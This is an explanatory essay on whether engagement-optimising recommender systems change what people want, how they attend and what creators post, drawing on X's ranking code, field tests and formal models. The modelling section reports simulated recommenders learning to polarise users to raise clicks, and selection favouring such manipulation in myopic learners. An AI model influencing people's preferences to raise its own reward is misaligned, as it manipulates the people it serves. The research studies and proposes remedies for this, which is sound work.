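# Whether Content-Optimising Algorithms Shape What People Want and Attend To: The Evidence from Social Media and the Move to Generated Content

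## How a feed chooses content, and what shaping a person would mean

A social media feed is a list of posts or videos that software selects and orders for each user. Engineers call this software a recommender system. Amazon and Netflix used early versions around 2000 to suggest products and films. Social platforms adopted them in the 2010s, and TikTok built its whole product around one. Most of these systems are designed to increase engagement, meaning the reactions a platform can measure, such as clicks, watch time, likes, comments, shares and return visits. Critics argue that, over time, these systems change what people make for the feed and what viewers want and attend to. Others usually reply that a feed mostly gives people what they already like. How far each side is right depends partly on what the software computes, which is simpler than its reputation suggests.

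### From catalogue to ranked list

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan described the common design of these systems in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). A platform's catalogue, the stock of existing items it can choose from, may hold billions of posts, far too many to assess while a user waits. A fast, rough step therefore cuts it to a few hundred candidates. A slower model then estimates how likely the user is to react to each candidate, based roughly on how similar users reacted to similar posts in the past. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of more than half a million videos.

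X, formerly Twitter, is the only major network to publish parts of its ranking code, though researchers complained in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) that an early release gave them little they could use. In the version X (2026) described in May, the system first loads the user's recent reactions and list of followed accounts. It collects new posts from those accounts and adds posts by strangers. To find the strangers' posts, it represents the user and every post as lists of numbers and looks for the closest matches. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts. A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, then predicts fifteen reactions to each remaining post, including a like, a reply, a pause to read, a block and a report. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth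 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the code, by August the model made about sixty predictions per post, and the system selected the 35 posts that reached the user from a few thousand candidates.

To put the posts in order, the system has to turn all these predictions into one number, the ranking score. It does so with a weighted sum:

ranking score = (weight of a like × predicted chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × predicted chance of a comment) + …

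Changing the weight given to one reaction can change the order of two posts, even for the same viewer. In this example, the weights are illustrative. The model gives post A a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a comment, and gives post B chances of 0.04 and 0.03. If a comment counts the same as a like, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.07, so A goes first. If a comment counts fifteen times as much, A scores 0.10 + 15 × 0.01 = 0.25 and B scores 0.04 + 15 × 0.03 = 0.49, so B goes first. B ranks above A whenever a comment is worth more than three likes.

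Real weights have been at least this lopsided. Narayanan reports that Facebook's 2018 formula counted a reshare as thirty likes, and that the company cut this to 1.5 in 2020 after finding that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation. X added its weights to the public code in August 2026, according to a TechCrunch report in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026), drawing on Business Insider, lists a like at 0.5 points, a repost at 1, a follow at 4, a reply at 5 and copying the post's link at 20. With these like and reply weights, post A scores 0.10 and post B 0.17.

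Negative reactions lower a post's score. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an AI-assisted summary of the code by a user, Peter Mick, lists the August weight for "not interested" as −43.2. If the model predicted a 0.002 chance of that response to post B, B would lose 0.086 points and fall behind A again. By December, on Mick's figures, the weight had changed to −55.72 and the weight for a like to 0.708, so a published list of weights can be out of date within months.

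As JOPR points out, these weights multiply a prediction about one viewer, not the number of likes or reports a post has already collected. Rare reactions need large weights to make any difference. If a viewer is ten times as likely to like a post as to reply to it, a reply weight ten times as large only makes the two count equally. So the August figures alone don't show whether X favours replies. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* reported that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said the company once favoured them but no longer does.

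Once the posts appear, the system logs which ones the user taps, skips and lingers over, and these records become training data for the next version of the model. Its individual predictions are poor. Narayanan put the share of recommended posts that draw a reaction below 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. On this account, these systems are powerful in aggregate because they find what will hold a large audience and match niche material to the few people who care for it. A feed therefore seems unlikely to steer one person with precision, though it could still change millions of people gradually.

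Every term in X's sum concerns one viewer's reaction to one post, and none represents what that viewer will want next month. Longer-run effects enter when engineers test a change on a random subset of users, check how often those users open the app, and keep the change if they open it more often. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a system rewarded for clicks can get more of them by making its users more predictable. This argument is weaker for a system that optimises only for the next click, because changing users would increase its reward less.

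### Four claims in one

People who say that algorithms shape us may mean any of four things, and evidence for one can be worthless for another.

The most modest claim is that the system selects content. Two people with different histories see different feeds, and neither feed matches a chronological list. This is delivery optimisation, which means choosing which existing items to show to whom, and when. Nobody seriously disputes that it happens, but which content it favours is an open question. Researchers can study this by comparing a ranked feed with an unranked one, without measuring what users think or want.

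A stronger claim is that ranking changes what people make. Creators practise content optimisation when they change the items themselves in response to measured reactions. Software can now make such changes too, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, plans to put generated content into its feeds. Testing the claim about creators requires evidence from the supply side, such as what they posted before and after a change in the ranking weights. If ranking does change what people make, it also affects people who never use a ranked feed, because they choose from the same changed supply of content.

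Another claim is that feeds change how long and how habitually people watch. This could be true even of someone whose tastes have not changed in ten years. Hours of use are easy to count, but to show a problem, a researcher also needs to know how much the person meant to watch.

People worry most that feeds change what their users want or believe. This is the hardest of the four claims to test, because the change would be in the person, and platforms record only what people do on them. A feed full of angry politics is good evidence of selection, but it is no evidence that anyone became angrier.

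### Preferences and attention

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which are inferred from a person's behaviour, from stated preferences, which the person reports when asked. Recommender systems rely mainly on revealed preferences because there is far more data on them. According to Narayanan, YouTube's engineers explained in 2016 that they trained on completed views instead of thumbs-up clicks and surveys because the viewing records were orders of magnitude larger. Narayanan also raises the objection that quick, automatic reactions are a poor guide to considered judgement. For example, someone may swipe past a doctor's advice on flu shots, then dwell on an angry video and regret it.

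The two kinds of preference differ on real platforms. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, users did not prefer the political tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking selected for them. Ziv Epstein and colleagues asked 715 X users about 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism, and compared the answers with the posts in each user's feeds. The algorithmic feed was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values, according to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). This second test is less direct, because a person who values tradition may still want to read its critics. Both studies found a mismatch between what the feed selected and what the person preferred or valued at one moment, and neither shows that the person changed.

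Stated preferences aren't necessarily the true ones, since people give answers that make them look good. Both research groups also warn that a feed built on stated preferences could become an echo chamber. Such a feed can also reduce how often people use the app. Around 2021, Facebook surveyed users on which posts were "bad for the world" and trained a model to push such posts down. Narayanan reports that the first version worked, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook deployed a weaker one. The drop could mean that people enjoy posts they disapprove of, or that outrage is good at bringing them back whether they enjoy it or not, and data on app openings can't show which.

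A preference shift is a change in what a person wants or likes that the system's choices helped to cause. The definition is neutral. Whether a shift is bad depends on other factors, such as whether the person would endorse it on reflection. A teenager who comes to love birdwatching through a feed has had a preference shift, and may be glad of it.

"Attention" also has two meanings, and people arguing about feeds often switch between them. It can mean the time someone gives to something. Companies tune feeds for session length and return visits because these represent attention they can sell to advertisers, as another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute puts it. It can also mean the ability to concentrate. Psychologists measure one part of that ability, sustained attention, by testing how well someone stays on a single task over time. A person could give a feed four hours a day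 and concentrate as well as ever on everything else, so figures for time spent don't measure the ability to concentrate.

### Telling a changed taste from a discovered one

Suppose a platform records a user clicking on 5 cycling videos in January and 20 in June. The feed appears to have turned this person into a cycling enthusiast.

The number of clicks on a topic is the number of items shown multiplied by the chance of a click on each. If a feed shows someone 50 cycling videos in January and 200 in June, and they click one in ten in both months, their clicks rise from 5 to 20 only because the feed showed more. Retraining can produce this pattern, since early clicks lead the system to show more of the same. A rising click rate could reflect growing interest, but the system may also have got better at picking cycling videos, or placed them nearer the top of the feed, where people look more.

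Suppose the user really has become more inclined to click on cycling videos. This could have happened in at least three ways, all of which would look the same in the logs. Perhaps the user would always have enjoyed cycling videos but had never come across one, in which case the feed discovered an existing taste. Recommender systems deliberately try out unfamiliar material to find such tastes, and Narayanan notes that the same practice may also lead users to acquire new interests. If that happened here, the feed caused a preference shift. Or the user may have fallen into a habit of tapping on cycling videos when bored, without liking them any more than before.

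An experiment could separate them. Take a large group of users and give a random half extra cycling videos for two months, then stop. Watch what both halves click on afterwards. Then, away from the app, let everyone choose from the same menu of unfamiliar clips on many subjects, and finally have everyone watch and rate the same cycling clips. Each explanation predicts a different result for the half that got the extra videos:

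| Source of the extra clicks | Still clicks more once the extra videos stop? | Picks cycling more often from the menu? | Rates the same clips higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More supply | No | No | No |
| Habit tied to the app | Yes, for a while | No | No |
| Discovered taste | Yes | Yes | No |
| Changed taste | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The ratings distinguish the last two rows. If the extra videos only helped people find out what they liked, similar people in the other half should enjoy the clips just as much once they watch them. If the extra videos changed people's taste, the half that saw them should enjoy the clips more.

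The line is still not perfectly sharp. People need several tries to enjoy some things, as many listeners do with jazz, so one short clip may not show the comparison group what they like. More clips would help, but they would also expose the group to what is being tested.

Outside researchers rarely control what a platform shows, so most of the available evidence doesn't come from experiments on real feeds. Mathematical models can show what would happen if a system pursued a given target and people responded in a given way, but not that people do respond that way. Field experiments, which randomly change real users' feeds, can establish cause, but only over the period they cover. Narayanan reports that Facebook found sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. Field experiments also miss effects that reach both groups. If ranking changes what creators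 post, for example, the comparison group sees the changed posts too. Researchers can run audit accounts to record what a platform recommends, but these can't show whether the recommendations change people, because no real person is using the accounts. Usage records follow real people, sometimes for years, but usually without a comparison group. Surveys can measure stated preferences and laboratory tests can measure concentration, but often in conditions unlike ordinary scrolling. Courts and regulators can compel companies to hand over internal documents, which are good evidence of what a company measured and believed, but weaker evidence that it was right.

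## Mathematical models of recommenders that change their users

Russell made his argument about predictable users in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about keeping AI systems under human control. He wrote that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on, so he expected feed algorithms to push users towards extremes. He counted the resurgence of fascism among the results.

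Russell claimed both that a click-maximising system would gain by changing its users and that existing systems were already doing so. In April 2021, someone posted a question online titled *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* The questioner accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do this but doubted that the systems in use at the time did. Changing people is hard, the questioner reasoned, so any gain from it would be too small to stand out from noise and from the larger gain of showing people what they already want. The questioner also distinguished changing what people want from introducing them to a new YouTube channel whose later videos they then click on.

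A model can test the questioner's doubt about the size of a recommender's incentive to change its users, because it shows how large that incentive would be under a given assumption about how people respond.

### Taste as something the system can move

An ordinary recommender treats a user's taste as a fixed fact to estimate. To formalise Russell's argument, researchers make taste part of the state, meaning the situation in which the system acts. Call the user's taste at step t uₜ and the item shown xₜ. The user's reaction earns the system a reward r(uₜ, xₜ), for example 1 for a click and 0 for no click. Showing the item may also alter the user, so the next taste, uₜ₊₁, depends on both uₜ and xₜ. The system then looks for the policy, or rule for choosing items, with the highest expected value of

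r(u₀, x₀) + γ r(u₁, x₁) + γ² r(u₂, x₂) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later reactions count. When γ is 0, only the next reaction counts, which is called short-horizon optimisation. As γ approaches 1, the system will give up a click now for several later, which is called long-horizon optimisation. Computer scientists call this set-up a Markov decision process, and reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding good policies in such a process by trial and error.

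Suppose a system can show a user one of two items. The user clicks on the ordinary item with probability 0.5 and the provocative item with probability 0.4. Seeing the ordinary item doesn't change the user, but each showing of the provocative item has a 0.2 chance of permanently raising the user's probability of clicking on it to 0.8. A short-horizon system that maximises only the chance of the next click shows the ordinary item every time, because 0.5 is greater than 0.4.

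The chance that the user hasn't moved before the nth showing is 0.8ⁿ⁻¹. The provocative item therefore gets 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹ expected clicks on that showing.

| Showing | Chance the user has already moved | Expected clicks on this showing | Running total, provocative | Running total, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 1.42 | 1.50 |
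| 4 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 2.02 | 2.00 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 14.02 | 10.00 |

The provocative policy takes the lead at the fourth showing and finishes about four clicks ahead. If the showings continue indefinitely, it wins for any γ above 0.625, so the system doesn't need to plan very far ahead.

The result depends heavily on how easily the user changes. If each showing has a 1% chance of changing the user, instead of 20%, the provocative policy yields only about 8.7 expected clicks over 20 showings and doesn't catch up with the ordinary policy until the 62nd showing. The incentive to change the user still exists at 1%, but a system would need a long horizon and a lot of data to find it.

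The system in this example gains because the moved user clicks more, not because the user is more predictable. A user who predictably never clicked would bring it no gain. Russell's version also requires that a system can serve predictable people better. The example fits the YouTube channel case equally well, because every number stays the same if 0.2 is instead the chance that a showing helps someone discover a taste they already had.

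### Three models of changeable users

Between 2020 and 2022, several groups built models of this problem and ran algorithms in them. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) starts by defining "user tampering". The definition compares two policies learned by the same system, one trained in the real world and one trained in a world where recommendations don't affect what users later prefer. If the two policies would ever recommend different things in the same situation, the real-world policy exploits user tampering. This definition doesn't depend on what the system intends, and it is broad enough to include a policy that helped people acquire a taste they were glad of.

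In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the system makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. Five kinds of user start with different click probabilities. The "strong left" user, for instance, clicks on left-wing posts with probability 0.4 and on the others with probability 0.1. Kasirzadeh and Evans cited studies in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation, and assumed that each post from the other side makes a partisan user more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a maximum probability of 0.75. They trained the system with Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state.

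With left-wing users, the trained system spent roughly the first quarter of the session showing left-wing and centrist posts, which revealed what kind of user it was dealing with. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, which these users rarely clicked on. By then the users had become keener on left-wing posts, and the system showed them those for the rest of the session. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrists, whose preferences no post could change in this model, just what they liked. The system went through the same phases with kinds of user that were absent from its training.

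For comparison, the researchers wrote a crude rule that picks sources at random for the first third of the session and then sticks with whichever did best, and it earned a similar total reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans found this worrying because the algorithm kept converging on the polarising policy when a mostly harmless one earned about as much reward. But the result also supports the 2021 questioner, because even in a simulation built to reward tampering, most of the reward came from matching people with what they liked. A company that switched to the crude rule would have lost little.

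Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, needed no planning at all to get large changes. In their model, taste and items are both directions in space, represented by vectors p and q of length one. The user's affinity for an item is the inner product p·q, which runs from −1 to 1. After each showing, taste moves by

new p ∝ p + η (p·q) q

where η is a step size and the result is rescaled to length one. If the user likes the item, their taste turns towards it. If they dislike it, their taste turns away.

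Dean and Morgenstern proved that if the system keeps showing the same item, the user's taste converges on it from any positive starting affinity. With an illustrative step size of 0.1, a user who begins with an affinity of 0.2 reaches about 0.81 after 20 showings and 0.99 after 40. Maximising engagement is therefore nearly trivial in this model, because the system only has to find something the user mildly likes and repeat it. A short-horizon system would also change its users, without gaining anything by looking ahead.

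It is harder to recommend things people enjoy without changing their tastes. Dean and Morgenstern gave an algorithm that draws items at random from a carefully chosen mixture, so that the items' effects on the user's tastes roughly cancel out. The algorithm needs a sufficiently varied catalogue and an estimate of the user's initial tastes, but making that estimate requires showing the user items, which shifts those tastes.

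Both of these papers specify in advance how users change. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) aimed to learn this from the kind of records a platform already has. They trained a neural network on histories of what users saw and chose. The network estimates a user's present taste from their history, and a fixed formula turns that taste into a probability of choosing each item on offer. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the choices users made. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers let it choose a set of items, then drew a simulated choice from the network, added that choice to the history and repeated the process.

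To decide which forecasts were worrying, they chose two "safe shifts" that they were prepared to trust and treated large departures from these as suspect, without trying to define bad changes. One safe shift is no change from the user's starting taste. The other, which they called the natural preference shift, is whatever change the user would undergo with a recommender that picks items at random. Their measure scores the items a user chose under the new recommender by the taste the same user would have had under a safe shift. The penalised system maximises the equally weighted sum of three scores: engagement by the user's current taste, starting taste and "natural" taste.

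They tested all this on simulated users, because nobody can look up a real person's true taste to check an estimate against. Taste was a point on a circle, and everyone started near 130°. Around 80° and 270° the researchers made choices less random, so the system could earn more from users who ended up there. These are the average totals per simulated user when the researchers gave the system full access to the true dynamics:

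| Recommender | Scored by current taste | Scored by starting taste | Scored by "natural" taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-horizon, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised long-horizon system had the highest engagement and drew users tightly into one region of the circle. Judged by their initial tastes, what those users ended up choosing had slightly negative value. The short-horizon system moved users in the same direction, but less. Carroll and colleagues described the loss of engagement from the penalty as slight, which seems an understatement, since engagement fell by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28.

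The penalised system still scored higher than the unpenalised one when the learned network replaced the true dynamics. But the network overestimated the total of the unpenalised system's three scores, giving 8.91 when the true total was 6.33. A company using the method as a safety check might therefore rank the systems correctly and still underestimate the damage.

### Selection without planning

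The standard objection to these models is that many deployed rankers, including X's, don't account for how a recommendation affects users' later behaviour. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) tested longer-horizon ranking on the image-sharing platform Pinterest. The existing models it used for comparison in search, related items and notifications predicted only immediate engagement.

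Their paper also shows that the objection is losing force, because Pinterest has since deployed the longer-horizon version in all of those places and on its home feed. The new models give a recommendation credit for what the user does later in the session, with later actions counting for less. Other companies have gone further towards reinforcement learning:

| Source | Test | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
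| *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) | Components of YouTube's reinforcement-learning recommender | Under 1% in watch time |
| *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) | Short-video feed of the Chinese platform Kuaishou, 20% of users, two months | 0.131% in watch time, 0.021% in weekly retention |
| *RecoMind* (2025) | A video platform, 40 million users, against a ranker that looks one step ahead | 8.85% in watch events |
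| Wang and colleagues | Pinterest home feed, reward for deeper sessions, three to four weeks | 0.10% in time spent, 0.1% in weekly active users |

In the worked example, looking ahead raised clicks by 40%. Most of the gains measured in real systems are hundreds of times smaller, and part of them must come from better sequencing, such as opening with a video that leads naturally to others. So changing tastes seems to contribute little, if anything, to these gains within the length of a test. However, the older ranker may also be changing its users, and a test that compares the two rankers can't detect a change common to both.

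Pinterest uses one of its new rewards to steer people deliberately beyond their established interests. Wang and colleagues wrote that retention depends partly on "helping users build connections to new use cases over time". Their system summarises each user's history as clusters of interests and counts an item as new if its similarity to every cluster is below 0.6. In training, they doubled the weight of examples in which a user engaged with such an item. The share of weekly users who engaged with two or more use cases rose by 0.18%. The click records can't show whether those people acquired new tastes or found items that suited tastes they already had, and many of them may have been pleased with the new recommendations.

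Supporters of Russell's argument can answer the objection better by pointing to A/B tests than to reinforcement learning. Companies run these randomised tests on their users and keep the versions of a ranker that win. A version that happens to change its users in a way that raises the company's measurements tends to win, even though no part of it involves any planning.

In the worked example, a company tests a new ranker against its old one. Both optimise only for the next click, but the new one overestimates how often people click on provocative items and therefore shows them. If each user sees three items during the test, the old ranker gets 1.50 clicks to the new one's 1.42, and the company drops the new one. If each user sees twenty, the new ranker gets 14.0 clicks to the old one's 10, and the company keeps it.

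Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) demonstrated the effect in simulation in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change that an algorithm causes in the data it will later receive, for instance by changing its users or driving some of them away. An incentive to cause this shift can be hidden, meaning that it exists but the algorithm behaves as if it didn't. Their experiments tested what leads an algorithm to act on the incentive.

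In one test, a learner repeatedly chooses between two actions. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by one point in the next round, while defecting has neither effect. The learner's discount factor is 0, meaning that only immediate reward counts, so it should always defect. Ordinary learners nearly always did. A second version of the test trained many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaced the worst-scoring 20% with copies of learners from the best-scoring 20%. With large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating. Each learner was still trained only on its immediate reward, but the selection process favoured those that happened to cooperate, because cooperating raised their later scores.

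Setting the discount factor to 0 does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour, even without selection. In one variant, a Q-learning algorithm with these settings cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It mostly repeated its last action, so it tended to be cooperating when it received the payoff from having cooperated before, and its estimates attributed that payoff to the current move instead of the earlier one.

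Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. Seeing an article makes a simulated user more interested in its topic, and users who like what they see come back more often. Adding selection made the recommender's accuracy improve faster, and it also sped up changes in users' interests and in the mix of users. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those trained with selection caused more change than equally accurate ones trained without it. Below that level they caused less, which suggests that only fairly capable systems benefit from the incentive.

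One proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates learners among environments so that none benefits from changes it made earlier. It worked in the simple tests but failed in the news recommender. Ordinary A/B testing already includes a weak form of context swapping. When a company draws new random groups for its next experiment, users changed by an earlier version are spread across all the groups, so they give no version an advantage. Selection can therefore favour only changes to users that improve a version's results within a single test, which makes the length of tests important.

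*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and over 100,000 experiments a year. A typical experiment lasts between three days and three months, and at least seven platforms have run single-feature tests for three months or more. The participants all agreed that their companies care most about long-term business results. The companies can't measure these directly in tests of normal length, so they extrapolate from short ones. Experimental results are one of several inputs to a launch decision.

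Such tests could miss much of a slow change in users. The workshop participants reported that when a social media company changes its ranking, the effect on daily active users takes around a month to reach half its eventual size. If the effect approaches its eventual size exponentially, a two-week test captures a little over a quarter of it. That could still be enough to identify the better-performing version. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix tests in which the decision at two weeks matched the decision at two months 95% of the time.

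In the exceptions, the better feed reduced some measure of engagement at first but increased use later. Facebook once removed several quality terms, including one against clickbait, from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube marked down "trashy" and tabloid-style videos and lost 0.5% of watch time in three weeks, then more than recovered it within three months. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports a similar pattern after YouTube switched in 2012 from maximising clicks alone to clicks combined with watch time, which reduced clicks at first and raised retention later. In all three cases people adapted to the feed over months, apparently learning to use the worse feed less. Selecting for long-run retention would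 therefore have benefited users in these cases.

Companies know that their users adapt. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects* (Simionato, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "user learning" and offers a way to estimate its long-run effect from short tests, including the loss from users who leave. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a two-month test at Pinterest with about 12 million users in each group. A ranker trained on whether people return to content raised returns over seven days more than returns within the same day, and the number of active users rose by around 0.1%.

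The record shows that platforms select among versions with a focus on retention, and that users change their behaviour over the months after a ranking change. It includes no case in which anyone traced a winning version's advantage to altered tastes. All the measurements above are of what people did on the platform, and habit, better matching or a dispute with a rival app could produce the same numbers.

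### What assumed users leave out

In each of the early simulations, users changed because the researchers programmed them to. Krueger and colleagues stressed that the shift in their news recommender happens "by construction". Carroll and colleagues acknowledged choosing a set-up in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change users, and wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence occurs in practice. The simulations are good evidence that standard algorithms will find and use such an incentive when it is large enough, but they do not show how large it is on TikTok.

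The rules also contradict one another. When a feed shows people something they dislike, they become more interested in it in Krueger and colleagues' model, but turn further away from it in Dean and Morgenstern's. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's, partisans who see posts from the other side become fonder of posts from their own. A tactic that works on one kind of user can therefore backfire on another. Dean and Morgenstern also point out that boredom would reverse their feedback loop, since a bored user likes an item less each time it returns. Choosing among these rules requires experiments on real people, including field tests that change their feeds.

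Carroll and colleagues' learned network was meant to avoid this problem but only partly does, because it still relies on an assumed formula linking taste to choice. In their simulations, the estimates held up reasonably well when that formula was somewhat wrong, which they could check because they had built the users themselves. With real records, the network can be tested on how well it predicts choices, but two different accounts of what happened to someone's taste may predict the same choices.

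*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a field experiment with its own formal model, makes this worry more specific. Suppose a system underestimates how much someone likes a category. It rarely shows the category, so the person has few chances to reveal the liking, and the estimate stays too low. If a temporary campaign then puts more of the category into the feed, the person responds, the system corrects its estimate, and the feed stays different after the campaign ends. The person's viewing changes lastingly even though their taste stays the same. Researchers could mistake this for a change in taste, even in a randomised experiment on a real feed, unless they measure taste outside the feed.

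Real users may also resist a recommender's influence, for example by not clicking on a video because of how it might change their feed. Mollabagher (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, modelled people who sometimes ignore recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting too far, and compared how different policies for doing so affect drift and enjoyment. The earlier models omit this behaviour because their users react only to individual items, not to the system that recommends them.

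### Which changes would be wrong

Even with perfect measurements, a designer would still have to decide which changes to prevent, because the verdict on a feed can depend on whether it is judged by the user's original tastes or by their changing ones. In the worked example, if click probability is treated as a measure of liking, 20 provocative items are worth 20 × 0.4 = 8 by the user's original tastes and 20 ordinary ones are worth 10, so the user would have been better off with the ordinary feed. By the user's tastes as they change during the feed, the provocative items are worth 14.0.

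*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) represents this ambiguity mathematically. A standard Markov decision process has one reward function. The paper's "dynamic reward" version has one for each way the person might come to evaluate things, so the same event can be good under one and bad under another. The paper argues that existing ways of training AI systems to follow human preferences may systematically reward questionable influence in this setting.

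A penalty like Carroll and colleagues' still requires someone to choose how much weight to give the user's original taste, because the data don't determine it. If the worked example includes a score for the original taste, weighted the same as current engagement, the provocative policy still scores higher, by 22.0 to 20. The ordinary policy scores higher only if the original taste gets slightly more than twice the weight of current engagement.

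Carroll and colleagues' baseline is also open to dispute. They first imagined natural change as what would happen to someone who could see all available content and fully control how their tastes developed. Since nobody can collect data on such a person, they used a random feed instead. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, thought the reasoning was promising but the execution was lacking. Some people welcome the changes a feed causes, and a rule that penalises every departure from a random feed would penalise those changes too. Carroll and colleagues conceded much of this, calling their approach conservative and saying they did not want a system that actively prevents people's tastes from changing.

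Ashton and Franklin would look instead at meta-preferences, which are people's preferences about their own preferences. Someone may enjoy a film but wish they didn't. One of the two dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so a recommender that changed his taste would benefit him. People also tend to be happier with changes they set out to make themselves than with changes somebody else engineered. On this view, a recommender should find out which changes a user would welcome, perhaps by asking permission first, much as film classifications warn viewers before a film begins.

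Krueger and colleagues instead proposed removing the system's incentive to change people's tastes. They distinguished this from giving it an incentive to preserve tastes, which might stop people from changing their minds after hearing a good argument. An advantage of their approach is that nobody has to decide which tastes are acceptable. Ashton and Franklin doubted that causal methods of this type are enough, because a system can cause changes that the user welcomes. But the approach still allows such changes and only stops the system from optimising for them, which would be a loss mainly for people who want a feed to help them change.

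Later theory has moved towards Ashton and Franklin's position. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values, and argue that all four form partly through interaction with technology, from video feeds to chatbots that people use as therapists. They would judge a system partly by whether people endorse, on reflection, how their preferences develop under its influence. This standard fits ordinary moral judgement better than a random feed does, but it is much further from anything a platform can compute, since viewing records mostly capture short-term wants.

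Ashton and Franklin themselves raised a weakness in asking people for consent. A system allowed to change only what its users are willing to have changed could first make them more willing. Ashton and Franklin left open how hard that would be.

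## How ranking changes the content people make

In the previous section's models, users' tastes could change, but the recommender had a fixed stock of items. On real platforms, people keep adding to the stock. A recommender that only picks from existing posts can still affect what people post next. By deciding how many people see each post, it limits how many likes, comments and shares the post can collect. Creators see these numbers, often within hours, and make more of what did well, whether they or someone else posted it. These new posts then join the stock that the recommender picks from.

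The mix of posts can also change because some creators quit, even if nobody changes their style. Suppose that 50 calm and 50 angry creators each post once a day, and the feed gives angry posts a bigger audience. If 10% of the remaining calm creators get discouraged and quit each month, but only 2% of the angry ones do, about 27 calm and 44 angry creators are left after six months. The angry share of posts has risen from 50% to 62.5%. Viewers would see the same shift if calm creators had learned to be angry, so anyone who claims that ranking changes the creators themselves has to rule out differences in who quits.

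### Headlines tested on readers

Upworthy, a website founded in 2012 to spread stories through social media, optimised its content by hand. Its editors commonly wrote 25 headlines for a story, then tested the most promising on randomly chosen visitors to see which drew the most clicks.

*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments, which compared a little over four headlines each on average. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The average click rate was 1.39%, so an extra negative word added about three clicks per 10,000 views.

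Tone seems to explain only a small part of a headline's success. In one experiment, all four headlines contained a negative word, yet their click rates ranged from 0.66% to 1.10%. Some of that variation is probably due to chance, since the average headline got only about 3,800 views. But a publisher can gain more by testing many versions and keeping the one with the highest click rate than by just adding negative words. Upworthy's writers used slightly more positive words than negative ones. Click rates fell as the site aged, and Robertson and colleagues took this to mean that its style worked best while it was new.

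These experiments show which wording readers click on. They don't show how a ranking system affects writers, because they took place on Upworthy's own site, where people made the editorial decisions. But they do suggest that any feed ranked by clicks will slightly reward writers for negative wording.

### Whether attention makes people post more

For ranking to influence creators, they have to care about the numbers. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, tested this with a theory that psychologists developed for animals pressing levers for food. The theory balances two costs. Posting again quickly takes effort, while waiting means missing out on likes. In a simple version, if τ is the time between posts, the effort costs C/τ and the waiting costs Rτ, where R is the average rate at which likes come in. The total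 cost is lowest when

τ = √(C/R)

so someone whose likes come in four times as fast should post twice as often.

The researchers analysed more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three forums about fashion and gardening. They fitted a model in which people keep updating their estimate of the rate at which they receive likes. For about 70% of the Instagram users, this model explained the timing of posts better than one in which likes made no difference. Instagram users waited about eight hours (18%) less between posts when their estimated rate of likes was high than when it was low.

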